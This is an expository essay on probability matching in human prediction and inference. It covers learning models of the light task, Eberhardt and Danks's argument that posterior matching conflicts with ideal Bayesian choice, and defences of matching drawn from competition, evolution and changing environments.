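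When Schulze and colleagues analysed the two countries separately, the Canadian students maximised significantly less when they had to remember digits, while the Australians maximised somewhat more, but not significantly. They had no reason to expect this difference and looked for it only after the main analysis, so it needs to be tested in another experiment before anyone bases a theory on it.

This failed replication removes an important piece of evidence for pattern search, but it doesn't support expectation matching much either. If people need spare attention to override their first idea, those who had to remember digits should have matched more, and overall they didn't. Two opposite effects could have cancelled out, but the main results don't show that they did.

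Studies of individual differences also give mixed results. Koehler and James cite research in which maximisers reported higher SAT scores than matchers. General ability may help a person think of maximising. They also note that some studies of people learning the odds have found less maximising among those with greater working memory capacity, perhaps because matching over many trials is complicated and a good memory makes it easier to keep up.

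### Learning that never settles

Ordinary learning from reward should eventually make people maximise, because predicting the likelier light earns a reward more often. Koehler and James note that people's choices don't improve when they watch outcomes without making predictions, but do improve when they get feedback on their own predictions. This is what one would expect if rewards gradually strengthen the better choice, but it doesn't explain why so many people still don't choose it every time.

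Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to explain matching with a mathematical model of the choices of 84 young adults, who each made 300 predictions with 70/30 odds. In the last hundred trials, these people chose the more likely side 77% of the time on average, so as a group they overmatched slightly.

The model gives each side a score, which starts at zero. Call the scores L and R. The probability of predicting left is

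1 / (1 + e^(−θ(L − R)))

The number θ controls how strongly the difference between the scores affects the choice. The person guesses at random when θ is zero and almost always picks the side with the higher score when θ is very large. Feher da Silva and colleagues use the term "exploration" for the remaining tendency to pick the side with the lower score.

After each trial, the scores change as follows:

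new score = A × ρ × old score + u

Here u is 1 for the side that was correct and 0 for the other. A and ρ, both between 0 and 1, reduce the old score. A represents forgetting, and ρ represents recency, which means giving less weight to older outcomes.

Someone who looks for patterns keeps separate scores for each recent history, such as "left then left" or "left then right". Each trial updates only the scores for the history that has just occurred, while the others fade through forgetting. Looking for patterns slows learning because each set of scores draws on fewer trials.

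Feher da Silva and colleagues estimated typical values of 0.99 for A, 0.96 for ρ and 0.23 for θ. Although A and ρ are both close to 1, together they make scores lose about 5% of their value on every trial. For someone who isn't looking for patterns, the score for the likelier side settles near 14 and the other near 6. With a difference of 8, the person chooses the likelier side about 86% of the time. If the less likely side is then correct three times in a row, the difference falls to about 4 and the probability of choosing the likelier side falls to about 72%. Without recency, the scores would lose only 1% per trial, the difference would grow towards 40, and the person would eventually choose the likelier side almost every time.

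The model suggested that about 85% of people were looking for patterns, nearly all of them simple ones involving the last one or two outcomes. To estimate how much each tendency mattered, the researchers simulated the experiment with one of them removed:

| Simulated experiment | Likelier side chosen in the last 100 trials |
|---|---|
| All tendencies present | 76% |
| No pattern search | 82% |
| No recency | 89% |
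| No exploration | 94% |

On this evidence, most people look for patterns, but doing so hurts their performance much less than recency or exploration does. This conflicts with an earlier proposal by Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev that people look for patterns as long as 14 outcomes. Someone who did that would see so few examples of each 14-outcome sequence that their choices would come close to matching. But there are 16,384 such sequences, and people in the experiment behind the proposal had only a hundred trials.

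The model also produces approximate matching at other odds. With the same people and a thousand trials, it predicts they would choose an option with a 60% chance about 65% of the time, and one with a 90% chance about 90% of the time. The model has no step that estimates these probabilities or sets choices to match them. So matching in a long experiment doesn't show that a person was trying to match.

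The word "exploration" makes the result sound more informative than it is. Feher da Silva and colleagues use it for every choice that pattern search, recency and forgetting don't explain, and they acknowledge that they don't know why people make these choices. People learn nothing by choosing the less likely side in this task. Some may be bored, or may enjoy predicting the rarer outcome. One participant in Goodnow's 1955 experiments, quoted by Newell and colleagues, thought that "the real skill comes in winning on the right", where the reward was less frequent. Others may sometimes guess the less likely side because they expect it to come up. The model would classify those guesses as exploration too, even if expectation matching caused them.

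During the first hundred trials, people became less likely to choose the common outcome about four trials after the last rare one, roughly when another rare outcome would seem due. The model didn't predict this dip, which had disappeared by the last hundred trials. Feher da Silva and colleagues think expectation matching might explain it. They didn't change any of the four tendencies experimentally, so the percentages in the table depend on the model being a good description of how people choose.

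### How the explanations fit together

These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably matter at different times. A person who knows the odds may begin by planning seven greens and three reds, look for a pattern to decide where the reds should go, and gradually shift towards green as those guesses prove right more often. Koehler and James mention that people take longer to choose the less likely option, which might reflect a conflict between an intention to match and a habit of choosing the option that is usually right. They caution that the delay could also arise because people repeat the likelier choice more often and respond faster when repeating a choice.

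Different people may also match for different reasons, as Gaissmaier and Schooler concluded after finding that some people looked for patterns and others used win-stay, lose-shift. The theories conflict only in their strong versions, which treat one cause as necessary for matching. Looking for patterns can't be necessary if students who see only totals match just as much, and neither can a deliberate plan to match, because win-stay, lose-shift produces the same proportions without one.

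Expectation matching is the best-supported explanation when people are told the odds and get no feedback, although many also seem to misjudge how much they would gain by maximising. Its role is less clear in long experiments where people learn the odds. Recency effects and simple pattern search probably contribute there, but much of the failure to maximise is still unexplained.

Koehler and James treat matching as a mistake, and their best evidence is that many matchers agree once they see the alternative strategy. Barlow and colleagues also consider it a mistake, but they think matchers misjudge the payoffs rather than overlook a strategy. Gaissmaier and Schooler are less critical of people who look for patterns, since the habit helps when a pattern exists. Favoring recent outcomes could likewise help if the odds were changing. But both habits cost money when the draws are independent and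 the odds are fixed, and anyone who knows that these conditions hold has no need for either.

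## Why matching conflicts with the claim that people are ideal Bayesians

Many psychologists treat matching in the light task as a mistake, but researchers who run experiments on learning and inference usually count a very similar pattern as a success. They calculate the posterior an ideal Bayesian would reach from the evidence, ask each participant for one answer, and compare the share of participants who gave each answer with its posterior probability. If 40% of participants give an answer with a posterior probability of 0.4, they count this in the model's favour.

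In 2011 Eberhardt and Danks objected that ideal Bayesians wouldn't show probability matching. In the usual experiment, as they describe it, participants hear a story that sets out the possible explanations for something. The story is usually new to them, so they should all begin with nearly the same priors. It also gives them no reason to favour an explanation other than how probable it is. They then see some evidence and say which explanation is most likely. Often a control group answers without seeing the evidence, which shows what people believed beforehand.

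### What gave the deer itchy spots

Eberhardt and Danks's main example is a picture-book experiment from *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?* (Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths, 2007), in which preschool children heard two stories. In one, a deer runs in two places every morning and gets itchy spots. One place is always the cattails (tall marsh plants), and the other changes, from a pine grove on Monday to a garden on Sunday. In the afternoons the deer does other things and has no spots. At the end, the child says whether the spots came from running in the garden or in the cattails.

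The other story has the same structure but is about a rabbit who is nervous about show-and-tell. Every morning she feels scared, eats something different and gets a tummy ache. The child says whether the ache came from feeling scared or from eating Sunday's sandwich. Preschoolers usually deny that worry or fear can make anyone ill, so the evidence in this story conflicts with what they already believe. Some children heard about the whole week, while others heard only the Sunday page.

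Bonawitz, Griffiths and Schulz (2006) describe the model more fully in *Modeling Cross-Domain Causal Learning in Preschoolers as Bayesian Inference*. Each story has eight possible causes, one that recurs and seven that change. Each cause either produces the symptom or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. The prior probability that a cause produces the symptom is 0.4 for a physical cause and 0.1 for a mental one. A real cause always produces the symptom, and when none is present, the symptom appears with probability 0.001.

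If the cattails cause itching, they account for all seven mornings. If they don't, then almost certainly each of the other seven places causes itching, which is unlikely from the start. Bayes' rule compares

0.4 × 1 = 0.4

for the cattails with

0.6 × 0.4⁷ ≈ 0.001

for the alternative, so the posterior probability that cattails cause itching is above 0.99. The child's question is slightly different, because the garden might cause itching too. The evidence leaves the probability of that at about 0.4, and if both places are causes, the model divides the credit for Sunday's spots equally between them. The answer "cattails" therefore gets about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. For the rabbit, fear starts at only 0.1, but seven different foods that all cause tummy aches are still much less likely, and "feeling scared" ends up at 0.79.

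Schulz and colleagues predicted children's answers by setting the probability of choosing an explanation equal to its posterior probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the available answers add up to 1. They give no separate argument for this rule, which is posterior matching. They also tested 20 children on a version of the rabbit story with three possible causes: fear, a food and a drink. The table compares the model's predictions with the answers of the four- and five-year-olds, the only group whose beliefs changed in both stories.

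| What the children heard | Model's probability for the recurring cause | Children who chose it | Ideal choosers who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, Sunday only | 0.50 | 8 of 16 | Any number (a tie) |
| Deer, whole week | 0.80 | 16 of 16 | 16 |
| Rabbit, Sunday only | 0.17 | 2 of 16 | 0 |
| Rabbit, whole week | 0.79 | 8 of 16 | 16 |
| Rabbit, whole week, three causes | 0.47 | 11 of 20 | 20 |

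Schulz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the model and the children's answers, and describe the children's judgments as "close to the probabilities entertained by an ideal Bayesian learner". But the correlation barely distinguishes matching from maximising, because a model in which every child picks the likelier answer, with an even split for the tie, also correlates with these results at about 0.8. Some of the answers also fit matching poorly. If each child chose "cattails" with probability 0.8, all 16 would do so only about 3% of the time. If each chose "feeling scared" with probability 0.79, half or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that the model predicted more answers of "feeling scared" than the children gave.

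The children who heard the whole deer story chose exactly as ideal choosers would. But half of them blamed the sandwich for the rabbit, which is harder to reconcile with ideal choice. Schulz and colleagues worried that the surprising evidence had confused these children into guessing, so they added a third cause. Children who were guessing would then choose fear a third of the time, but 55% chose it. The children had apparently learned something, yet nearly half still gave an answer that was less probable according to the model.

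### Four claims that can't all be true

Eberhardt and Danks object to treating a match with the posterior as the standard of success, and leave aside how well this particular model fits. Their example has three hypotheses with posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If 60 people all have these beliefs and want to be right, all 60 should choose the third hypothesis. By the usual test, however, the Bayesian model would do best if 18 people chose the first, 18 the second and 24 the third.

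Suppose three answers have posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Someone who always chooses the third answer is right 40% of the time. Someone who matches the posterior is right with probability 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34, and someone who ignores the evidence and guesses is right a third of the time. A matcher who calculates the posterior is therefore less than one percentage point more accurate than someone who guesses. Eberhardt and Danks find it odd that people would manage to revise probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is hard, but fail to pick the largest of three numbers, which is easy.

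They conclude that these four claims are inconsistent:

1. People are Bayesian about learning and inference.
2. People choose the option with the highest expected utility, given their beliefs.
3. Experiments succeed in controlling participants' priors and utilities.
4. The distribution of participants' answers matches the model's posterior.

Matching is consistent with ideal Bayesian inference when the posterior rules out all but a set of equally probable hypotheses. People who hear only the last page of the deer story can reasonably split evenly, because neither answer is better. But most experiments stop when one hypothesis is more probable than the rest and others are still plausible.

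Anyone who accepts the argument has to give up at least one claim. One option is to deny that people are Bayesian, which abandons the theory the experiments were supposed to support. Shalizi (2011) is most sympathetic to this option in *I was of three minds, / Like a tree*, a blog post about Eberhardt and Danks's argument. Shalizi adds that even a close match wouldn't show that people use Bayes' rule, because reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can change probabilities in much the same way. Estes's learning rule, for example, leads to matching in the light task without calculating a posterior. Schulz and colleagues also accept that an associative mechanism with suitable starting assumptions could have produced the children's answers.

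If people don't maximise expected utility, they could still follow Bayes' rule, but the case for calling their behaviour rational is weaker. Eberhardt and Danks write that people would then be "rational learners, but to no particular point". Two arguments for Bayes' rule fail to justify matching. The first, that violating the rule exposes people to sure losses, assumes that they use their probabilities to decide which bets to accept. The second is that, with enough evidence, the posterior settles on the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses, and no other method gets there faster in every possible situation. But this doesn't determine what people should answer while several hypotheses are still plausible, and the obvious choice is the most probable one.

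Another option is to relax the standard of rationality. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater propose that psychologists should use data on how people reason to help decide which rational principles apply to a task. Eberhardt and Danks reply that if the principles change with every task, calling behaviour rational only redescribes it. Oaksford and Chater accept that the principles also need independent support, so defending matching as rational would still require finding an independently supported principle that favours it.

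In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, a reply to other critics, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) say that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. When behaviour resembles the best solution to a problem, modellers suggest that this resemblance may explain the behaviour, whatever mental process produces it.

This doesn't remove the conflict, because the explanation still depends on the resemblance, and a 30/30/40 split doesn't look much like everyone giving the third answer. The reply does suggest a way forward, which is to look for an approximate method whose limitations would explain the split. (Danks and Eberhardt have separately asked for an account of what would make such a method rational.)

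If experiments don't control priors and utilities, each participant could be an ideal Bayesian, but this undermines the comparison with the model. Researchers calculate one posterior from one set of priors, and if participants began with very different priors, that posterior may not describe any of them. Researchers also use control groups and vary the details of their stories to detect or cancel out such differences, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why these precautions failed.

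The remaining option is to deny that people's answers match the posterior. The picture-book results give some reason to do so, because the children agreed too much about the deer and too little about the rabbit. Denying the match removes the inconsistency, but it also removes the evidence researchers used to support the model. It doesn't show that the children were maximising either, because ideal choosers with the model's posterior wouldn't have blamed the sandwich.

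### A matching group and a matching person

When researchers say that people match a posterior, they could mean either of two things. Eberhardt and Danks label them A and B:

- **Claim A:** the distribution of answers in a group matches the model's posterior.
- **Claim B:** each person chooses an answer by a method equivalent to drawing it at random from that person's own posterior.

If everyone has the model's posterior, claim B implies claim A, apart from chance variation. But claim A can hold without claim B, as it does with the mixture of maximisers and guessers in the light task. If 30 people in 100 are convinced of the first hypothesis, 30 of the second and 40 of the third, the group matches a posterior of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 although nobody in it is uncertain. Shalizi calls the inference from the group to its members a fallacy of composition.

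Researchers need more than one answer from each person to separate the claims. Suppose the posterior is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and each person answers the same question twice. If people draw a new answer at random each time, as claim B implies, their two answers will match with probability 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34. People with fixed opinions will nearly always give the same answer twice. The test is harder in practice because people remember their first answer and may want to be consistent. Each child in the picture-book experiment gave only one answer per story, so the even split over the rabbit could reflect eight children who believed in the fear explanation and eight who didn't, or 16 who were unsure.

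Some researchers have avoided the problem. Eberhardt and Danks mention work by Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert that models each person's priors and inferences individually. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to state probabilities, which they could compare with a posterior without assuming anything about how people turn beliefs into choices. Eberhardt and Danks doubt that these studies necessarily provide better support for Bayesian models, but the studies at least test something the models predict.

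If only the group matches, a defender of the claim that people are ideal Bayesians has to explain why people with the same evidence disagree in proportions that match the probabilities. If individuals draw their answers at random, the defender has to explain why this would be rational, for example because many people are competing for the same prize.

### A rule that describes choices without justifying them

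Psychologists had a formula for choosing in proportion to something long before Bayesian models became popular. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice that leads to what is now the standard rule. With an exponent added, the probability of choosing option x is

P(x) = v(x)^γ / Σ v(y)^γ

where v(x) is the weight the person gives to x, and the sum runs over all the available options. If the weights are posterior probabilities, γ = 1 gives posterior matching. At γ = 0 people choose at random, and as γ grows they come closer to always choosing the most probable option. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the share choosing the third option is 40% when γ is 1, 47% when it is 2, and 90% when it is 10.

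Luce's axiom has two parts. If people never choose one option over another when offered only those two, then removing the option they never choose doesn't change how they choose among the rest. The other part applies when fewer options are offered. For example, if people choose three options 30%, 30% and 40% of the time and the second is removed, they should choose the first and third in the same ratio as before, 30 to 40, or about 43% and 57% of the time.

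Eberhardt and Danks note that some psychologists would appeal to this axiom to support posterior matching. It gives less support than it seems to, because it doesn't specify where the weights come from. Someone whose weights are the squares or tenth powers of the posterior probabilities also satisfies the axiom. To get posterior matching, one has to assume separately that the exponent γ is 1.

More importantly, the axiom describes a regularity in what people choose but gives them no reason to choose that way. With any finite exponent, a person sometimes gives an answer they consider less likely to be true than another. Eberhardt and Danks add that the part about smaller sets already assumes that people choose each option with some probability, when the question is why a rational person would do that rather than pick the best option every time.

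The exponent helps measure how far people are from matching or maximising, but it also makes a model harder to refute. If researchers can set it after seeing the data, the same posterior can fit almost any level of agreement among participants. Marcus and Davis, in *Still searching for principles*, complain that Bayesian modellers have no general principle for choosing a choice rule. Some papers assume that people pick the most probable answer, some assume matching, and others use the median of the posterior. In one study of how people predict a bouncing ball, the modellers assumed that people pick the best answer. In another study of a very similar task, a team that included some of the same researchers used two separate rules that allow for some randomness, and fitted four parameters to the data.

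Griffiths and colleagues argue that Bayesian models are no more flexible than other kinds and that their assumptions are easier to see, because modelers have to state the priors, likelihoods and utilities. That is a fair comparison with many rival models. But their list doesn't include the choice rule, the assumption that Eberhardt and Danks say most papers leave out.

### Can slightly different maximisers produce the pattern?

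The most promising defence that Eberhardt and Danks consider comes from economics. It accepts that only the group matches, and it keeps both Bayes' rule and maximising. The economist Daniel McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which appeared in its published form in 1974, developed a model in which everyone picks the best option but people differ a little in how they value the options. For a hypothesis H, one person's value is

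U(H) = V(H) + e(H)

V(H) is the part of U(H) that everyone shares, and e(H) is a random deviation that varies by person and hypothesis. Each person chooses the hypothesis with their highest U. The choices look random to an observer who knows only V, although no individual has chosen at random.

McFadden's formula requires the deviations to follow a particular bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. Eberhardt and Danks call it a Weibull distribution, but it is now usually called a Gumbel distribution, and "Weibull" usually means a different one. The probability that a deviation is below x is exp(−exp(−x/s)), where s sets how widely people vary.

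The formula is easiest to derive as a race. A Gumbel deviation is −s times the logarithm of a random waiting time, of the kind where the event is equally likely to happen at any moment however long one has already waited. Choosing the highest U is then the same as choosing whichever event happens first, if the event for hypothesis H occurs at an average rate of exp(V(H)/s). In such a race, each event's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate. The share of people choosing hypothesis i is therefore

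exp(V(Hᵢ)/s) / Σ exp(V(Hⱼ)/s)

If being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0, the shared value of each answer is its posterior probability. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and s = 1, the formula gives shares of about 32%, 32% and 36%. The most probable hypothesis is still the most popular, but the shares are an exponential transform of the posterior, not the posterior itself. If there are two hypotheses and everyone knows which is true, the formula predicts that 27% of people will choose the false one, while posterior matching predicts that nobody will.

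Eberhardt and Danks consider this a serious problem, because researchers test Bayesian models by checking whether the shares equal the posterior. Making people more alike doesn't solve it. The standard deviation of the deviations is about 1.28 times s, which gives these results for the same three hypotheses:

| Standard deviation of individual differences | Share choosing the third answer |
|---|---|
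| 0.05 | 87% |
| 0.10 | 64% |
| 0.45 | 40% |
| 1.28 | 36% |

The standard deviation has to be about 0.45 to bring the share down to the 40% that matching requires, which is more than four times the gap between the best answer and the others. Eberhardt and Danks suggest that individual differences might explain the results even if they are too small for an experiment's controls to detect. These figures make that hard to believe if everyone cares about being right. It is more plausible if participants have little at stake, because a slight liking for one answer could then outweigh a small difference in probability.

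Even with the spread set at 0.45, choices don't exactly match other posteriors. When two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, about 76% of people choose the likelier one, and when one hypothesis is certain, about 5% still choose the other. An experiment with 16 children per group couldn't reliably distinguish 76% from 70%, so results that look like posterior matching may sometimes come from people doing something else.

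McFadden's formula gives exact matching if the shared value is the logarithm of the posterior probability and s = 1, because the exponential then undoes the logarithm and the shares equal the posterior. Eberhardt and Danks thought it was unknown whether any plausible kind of variation would produce exact matching. In effect, the variation here multiplies each person's probabilities by random errors instead of adding errors to them. This is plausible because Bayes' rule multiplies priors by likelihoods, so a person who misjudges the strength of some evidence will end up with a posterior that is wrong by some factor.

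The drawback is that matching requires errors of exactly the right size. With errors on the logarithmic scale, McFadden's formula becomes Luce's rule with γ = 1/s, where s is the size of the errors. If the errors are half the size that matching requires, γ is 2 and 47% of people choose the third answer.

The errors also have to be large. With two hypotheses, the required variation is equivalent to priors spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose some evidence is three times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. A maximiser will choose the first hypothesis unless their prior for it was below 0.25. If priors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 75% of people choose it, which equals the posterior of someone who began at 0.5. But if the experiment has kept everyone's prior between 0.4 and 0.6, they all choose it. A group of maximisers can therefore reproduce posterior matching exactly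 if the experiment has not controlled their priors at all. Eberhardt and Danks had anticipated that differences in priors would produce matching only in special cases, and that such a match would be largely an accident.

Weibull, Lindberg and Mattsson (2014), in *Extreme values, invariance and choice probabilities*, show that a wide class of distributions of individual variation leads to similarly simple formulas for the shares, without requiring the deviations to be added or multiplied in a particular way. This makes it easier to find a distribution that fits a given set of results, but it isn't a reason to think that people vary in that way. Shalizi asks why individual differences should happen to be exactly those that make a group's answers resemble the posterior of a person without such differences.

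Eberhardt and Danks knew of no study of Bayesian models that had measured the differences independently, but they think the idea deserves testing because its predictions are precise. Researchers could estimate how much people vary before they see any evidence, and use that estimate to predict how much they will disagree afterwards. If one group varies more than another, its answers should be more evenly divided, even when both groups see the same evidence and the model gives them the same posterior.

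## Problems for which matching would be the best choice

Some researchers accept that matching is a poor way to predict two independent lights, but defend it by suggesting that people are really solving another problem, for which matching is the best solution. Eberhardt and Danks think anyone who defends matching this way should also explain what the other problem is, how we could find that out, what makes the solution rational, and why people would solve that problem instead of the one in front of them.

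### Competing for the same food

Suppose food appears at place X on 75% of days and at place Y on the other 25%. A lone forager should go to X every day. Eberhardt and Danks add a rival, and each forager eats only if it picks the right place and the other doesn't.

Let q be the probability that the rival goes to X. On an average day, going to X earns 0.75(1 − q) meals and going to Y earns 0.25q. X is better when q is small and Y is better when q is large. They pay equally when

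0.75(1 − q) = 0.25q

which gives q = 0.75. If both foragers go to X with probability 0.75, neither can do better by changing, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The result holds for other odds too, because p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q always gives q = p.

Matching is only weakly optimal here, because a forager whose rival matches averages about 0.19 meals a day whatever it does, even if it always goes to X. The pair would eat much better if one always went to X and the other always went to Y, since no food would go to waste. Eberhardt and Danks assume that the foragers can't communicate, which makes that arrangement hard to reach.

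The equilibrium also depends on what happens when the foragers meet. If they split the food, going to X earns

0.75(1 − q) + 0.375q = 0.75 − 0.375q

and going to Y earns

0.25q + 0.125(1 − q) = 0.125 + 0.125q

X is now better for every value of q, so both foragers should maximise. Even if the rival always goes to X, half the food there is worth 0.375 meals, compared with 0.25 for all the food at Y.

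The equilibrium also depends on the number of foragers. If three foragers eat only when they are alone, at equilibrium each goes to X about 63% of the time. If ten foragers share whatever they find, the figure is about 76%. In a very large crowd that shares, it approaches 75%, because the food per forager is equal at the two places only when the crowd divides in proportion to the food. Ecologists call this division the ideal free distribution. Competition can justify matching, but small changes to the rules make the best strategy maximising or something in between.

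People do seem to adapt to whether competition rewards matching. Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015), in *Of matchers and maximizers*, ran two experiments in which people made repeated choices against a computer opponent. For some people, the opponent imitated their choices with some randomness, which made matching optimal, while for others its choices did not depend on theirs, which made maximising optimal. By the end, people in each condition had adopted the strategy that suited their opponent, whether or not they had been told the odds. Models of learning from reward could explain the difference only if they represented the opponent's behaviour.

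It may seem odd that imitation should favour matching, but a simple case shows how it can. Suppose two players split a prize of 1 when both pick the correct side, and the opponent chooses the likelier side at the same rate f as the person. The person's average winnings per trial are

pf − f²/2 + (1 − p)/2

which is highest when f = p. With 70/30 odds a matcher wins 0.395 per trial and a maximiser only 0.35, because a maximiser teaches the opponent to be in the right place every time. Against an opponent who ignores the person and picks sides at a fixed rate, maximising wins under the same sharing rule.

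These experiments are good evidence that matching can be a sensible response to a rival, but they are less helpful for explaining matching when there is no rival. The ordinary light task resembles the condition with the indifferent opponent, in which people learned to maximise, because nothing the person does affects the lights or the payment for a correct guess. A habit carried over from competition might explain some early matching, but these results suggest that people can lose the habit with experience.

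The defence fits experiments on inference even less well. When a child correctly infers that cattails gave the deer itchy spots, other children can still give the same answer. As Eberhardt and Danks put it, "true propositions are not a constrained resource". The hypotheses also don't differ in reward, so the posterior probabilities alone would have to prompt people to compete. Eberhardt and Danks know of little evidence that this happens.

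Biologists sometimes appeal to competition in the same general way. In the model from *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* (Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja, 2011), each fish in a group uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each of two refuges is the better one, partly from where other fish have gone, and then chooses each refuge with that probability. With one adjustable number, the model fits 19 sets of results from sticklebacks quite well. The next fish goes left about 69% of the time if one more fish has gone left than right, and about 83% of the time if two more have.

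Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja mention competition and changing probabilities as reasons matching might be optimal. But the fish in their model follow each other, and competition for space would push them apart. Like many Bayesian psychologists, they have a stronger reason for using matching, since it describes the data and strict maximising doesn't.

### Lineages that share their luck

Another defence considers populations instead of individuals. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) imagine creatures that live for one period, choose once between actions A and B, reproduce and die. In each generation, one action yields three offspring and the other yields none. The successful action varies between generations but is the same for every creature within a generation. Offspring inherit their parent's probability f of choosing A.

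Suppose conditions favour A with probability p. In a large population of creatures with the same f, a fraction f choose A. The next generation is 3f times as large as the last if conditions favour A, and 3(1 − f) times as large if they favour B. After T generations, k of which favoured A, the population has multiplied by

(3f)ᵏ × (3(1 − f))ᵀ⁻ᵏ

Over a long time, k/T approaches p, so the average growth in the logarithm of the population is

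log 3 + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p, so the lineage whose members match grows fastest.

With p = 0.7, the results for different types of creature are:

| Probability of choosing A | Average offspring in one generation | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | × 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.74 | × 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 1.98 | × 1.40 |
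| 1.0 | 2.10 | Dies out |

A maximiser can expect more offspring than a matcher, but all maximisers fail together the first time conditions favour B, so they have only a 3% chance of lasting ten generations. Population size is multiplied by the average number of offspring in each generation, so a single generation without offspring reduces it to zero.

The result depends on all the creatures facing the same conditions in each generation. If conditions vary independently from one creature to another, about 70% of those who choose A succeed in every generation. The population then grows by the average in the middle column, so maximisers grow fastest. Brennan and Lo prove more generally that natural selection favours whatever is best for the individual when risks are independent across individuals.

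For matching to be best, the wrong choice also has to be disastrous. Suppose the right action yields two offspring and the wrong one yields one. Long-run growth is then p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(2 − f), which peaks at f = 3p − 1. For p = 0.6 the peak is at f = 0.8, so the best type overmatches. For p = 0.7 the formula gives 1.1, but f can't exceed 1, so the best type always chooses A. Brennan and Lo see this as a strength, because the theory can explain why people match in some settings and not in others.

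Lo and colleagues tested this prediction with 82 volunteers at MIT, who made 200 guesses about whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear next. One star appeared 70% of the time. For some people, a correct guess earned two virtual dollars, worth five cents each, and a wrong guess earned nothing. If the payoffs were offspring, evolution would favour matching. For others, a correct guess earned two virtual dollars and a wrong guess earned one, which would favour maximising.

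The researchers excluded seven people who failed a simple attention check, along with everyone's first 50 guesses. As predicted, the people who earned nothing for wrong guesses chose the likelier star less often. The difference was narrowly significant (z = 2.01, one-sided p = 0.022). After adjusting for personal characteristics such as age and income, the odds of choosing the likelier star were about 1.5 times as high in the group that earned something either way.

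This result is surprising under ordinary theories of incentives, because the first group maximised less than the second even though being right rather than wrong was worth ten cents to them and five cents to the second group.

But the evolutionary explanation doesn't fit the details well. Neither group behaved as the model predicts, and Lo and colleagues acknowledge that a game paying about $20 is unlikely to affect how many children anyone has. The difference between the payoff schemes appeared only among people who said they had used a strategy. Only about 17 people said they hadn't, so this may be chance. If it isn't, it fits poorly with a theory in which the behaviour requires no thought, and with the experiment's use of pictures of film stars to try to trigger a more primitive kind of decision. The difference between the schemes might also arise because people are more tempted to switch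 after a guess that earns nothing.

A bigger difficulty is that, under the theory, maximising is the best choice in the experiment itself, because each person's pictures were independent of everyone else's. Lo and colleagues answer that people have tendencies that evolved under shared risks and can't always tell which kind of risk they are facing. This could explain why people would solve the wrong problem, but it still requires a tendency that evolved for one life-or-death choice per generation to govern 200 guesses worth a few cents each.

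The same algebra applies to a gambler who has to stake all their money on every round. The Kelly criterion implies that the money grows fastest in the long run if the gambler splits it 70/30 between the lights. Brennan and Lo point out that even then, maximising long-run growth is optimal only for someone with a particular attitude to risk. In the light task, however, winnings add up from round to round, so one bad guess can't wipe out earlier ones.

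### Worlds that change or repeat

Matching might also be a good way to predict events whose odds aren't fixed. According to Eberhardt and Danks, Morris Fiorina argued in 1971 that many experiments used sequences that weren't properly random, so participants could have thought the odds were changing. Eberhardt and Danks reply that people also match when they appear to think the odds are stable, and that changing odds don't necessarily make matching optimal.

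The second reply is correct, but there are plausible situations in which the best predictor matches. Suppose the left light comes on 70% of the time overall, but the lights come in runs. After a right light, the next is right with probability 0.6, and after a left light, the next is left with probability 0.83. The best prediction is always whichever light came on last. Someone who follows this rule predicts left on 70% of trials and is right 76% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who always predicts left. This person matches by maximising, because they pick the more probable light on every trial, and which light is more probable depends on the last one.

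With independent draws, the same rule is correct only 58% of the time. An ideal Bayesian who expected runs would discover this fairly quickly. In 300 trials at 70/30 odds, the right-hand light comes on about 90 times. It would come on again in the next trial after about 54 of those if the runs were real, but after only about 27 if the draws were independent. That difference is far too large to be chance. An expectation of runs can therefore explain why a Bayesian would match early in an experiment, but to explain matching after several hundred trials, the expectation would have to be unusually resistant to evidence.

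Green, Benson and colleagues (2010) developed this kind of defence furthest in *Alterations in choice behavior by manipulations of world model*. They compared two ways of learning the value of an action: building it up slowly from experience, or working out what process produces the outcomes and using that to predict them. They showed that an ideal Bayesian learner of the second kind can match, even though it always takes the option it considers best, if it starts with beliefs about the process that are plausible in everyday life but wrong for the experiment. When they gave people cues that suggested different processes but kept the outcomes statistically identical, people's choices changed as the model predicted.

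Of Eberhardt and Danks's four claims, this defence keeps Bayes' rule and maximising but requires that the experimenter did not control people's priors. It is the most promising of these defences for the light task, because the cues make it possible to test what people believe instead of assuming it. It is less able to explain why people match after learning exactly how a die or a set of cups works.

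Evolution in a world full of patterns could have similar effects. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, simulated creatures with small neural networks that had to predict a repeating string of 0s and 1s. Two-thirds of the digits were 1s, and the strings ranged from 3 to 729 digits. The creatures that predicted best left the most descendants. After 1,000 generations, the researchers tested the survivors on the same digits in random order.

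Creatures that had evolved with short strings, especially those with larger networks, had learned to predict the strings almost perfectly. When the digits were shuffled, leaving no pattern to learn, these creatures matched and were right about 56% of the time. Creatures whose strings were too long to learn had come to predict 1 every time. They did the same on the shuffled digits and were right more often, about 67% of the time.

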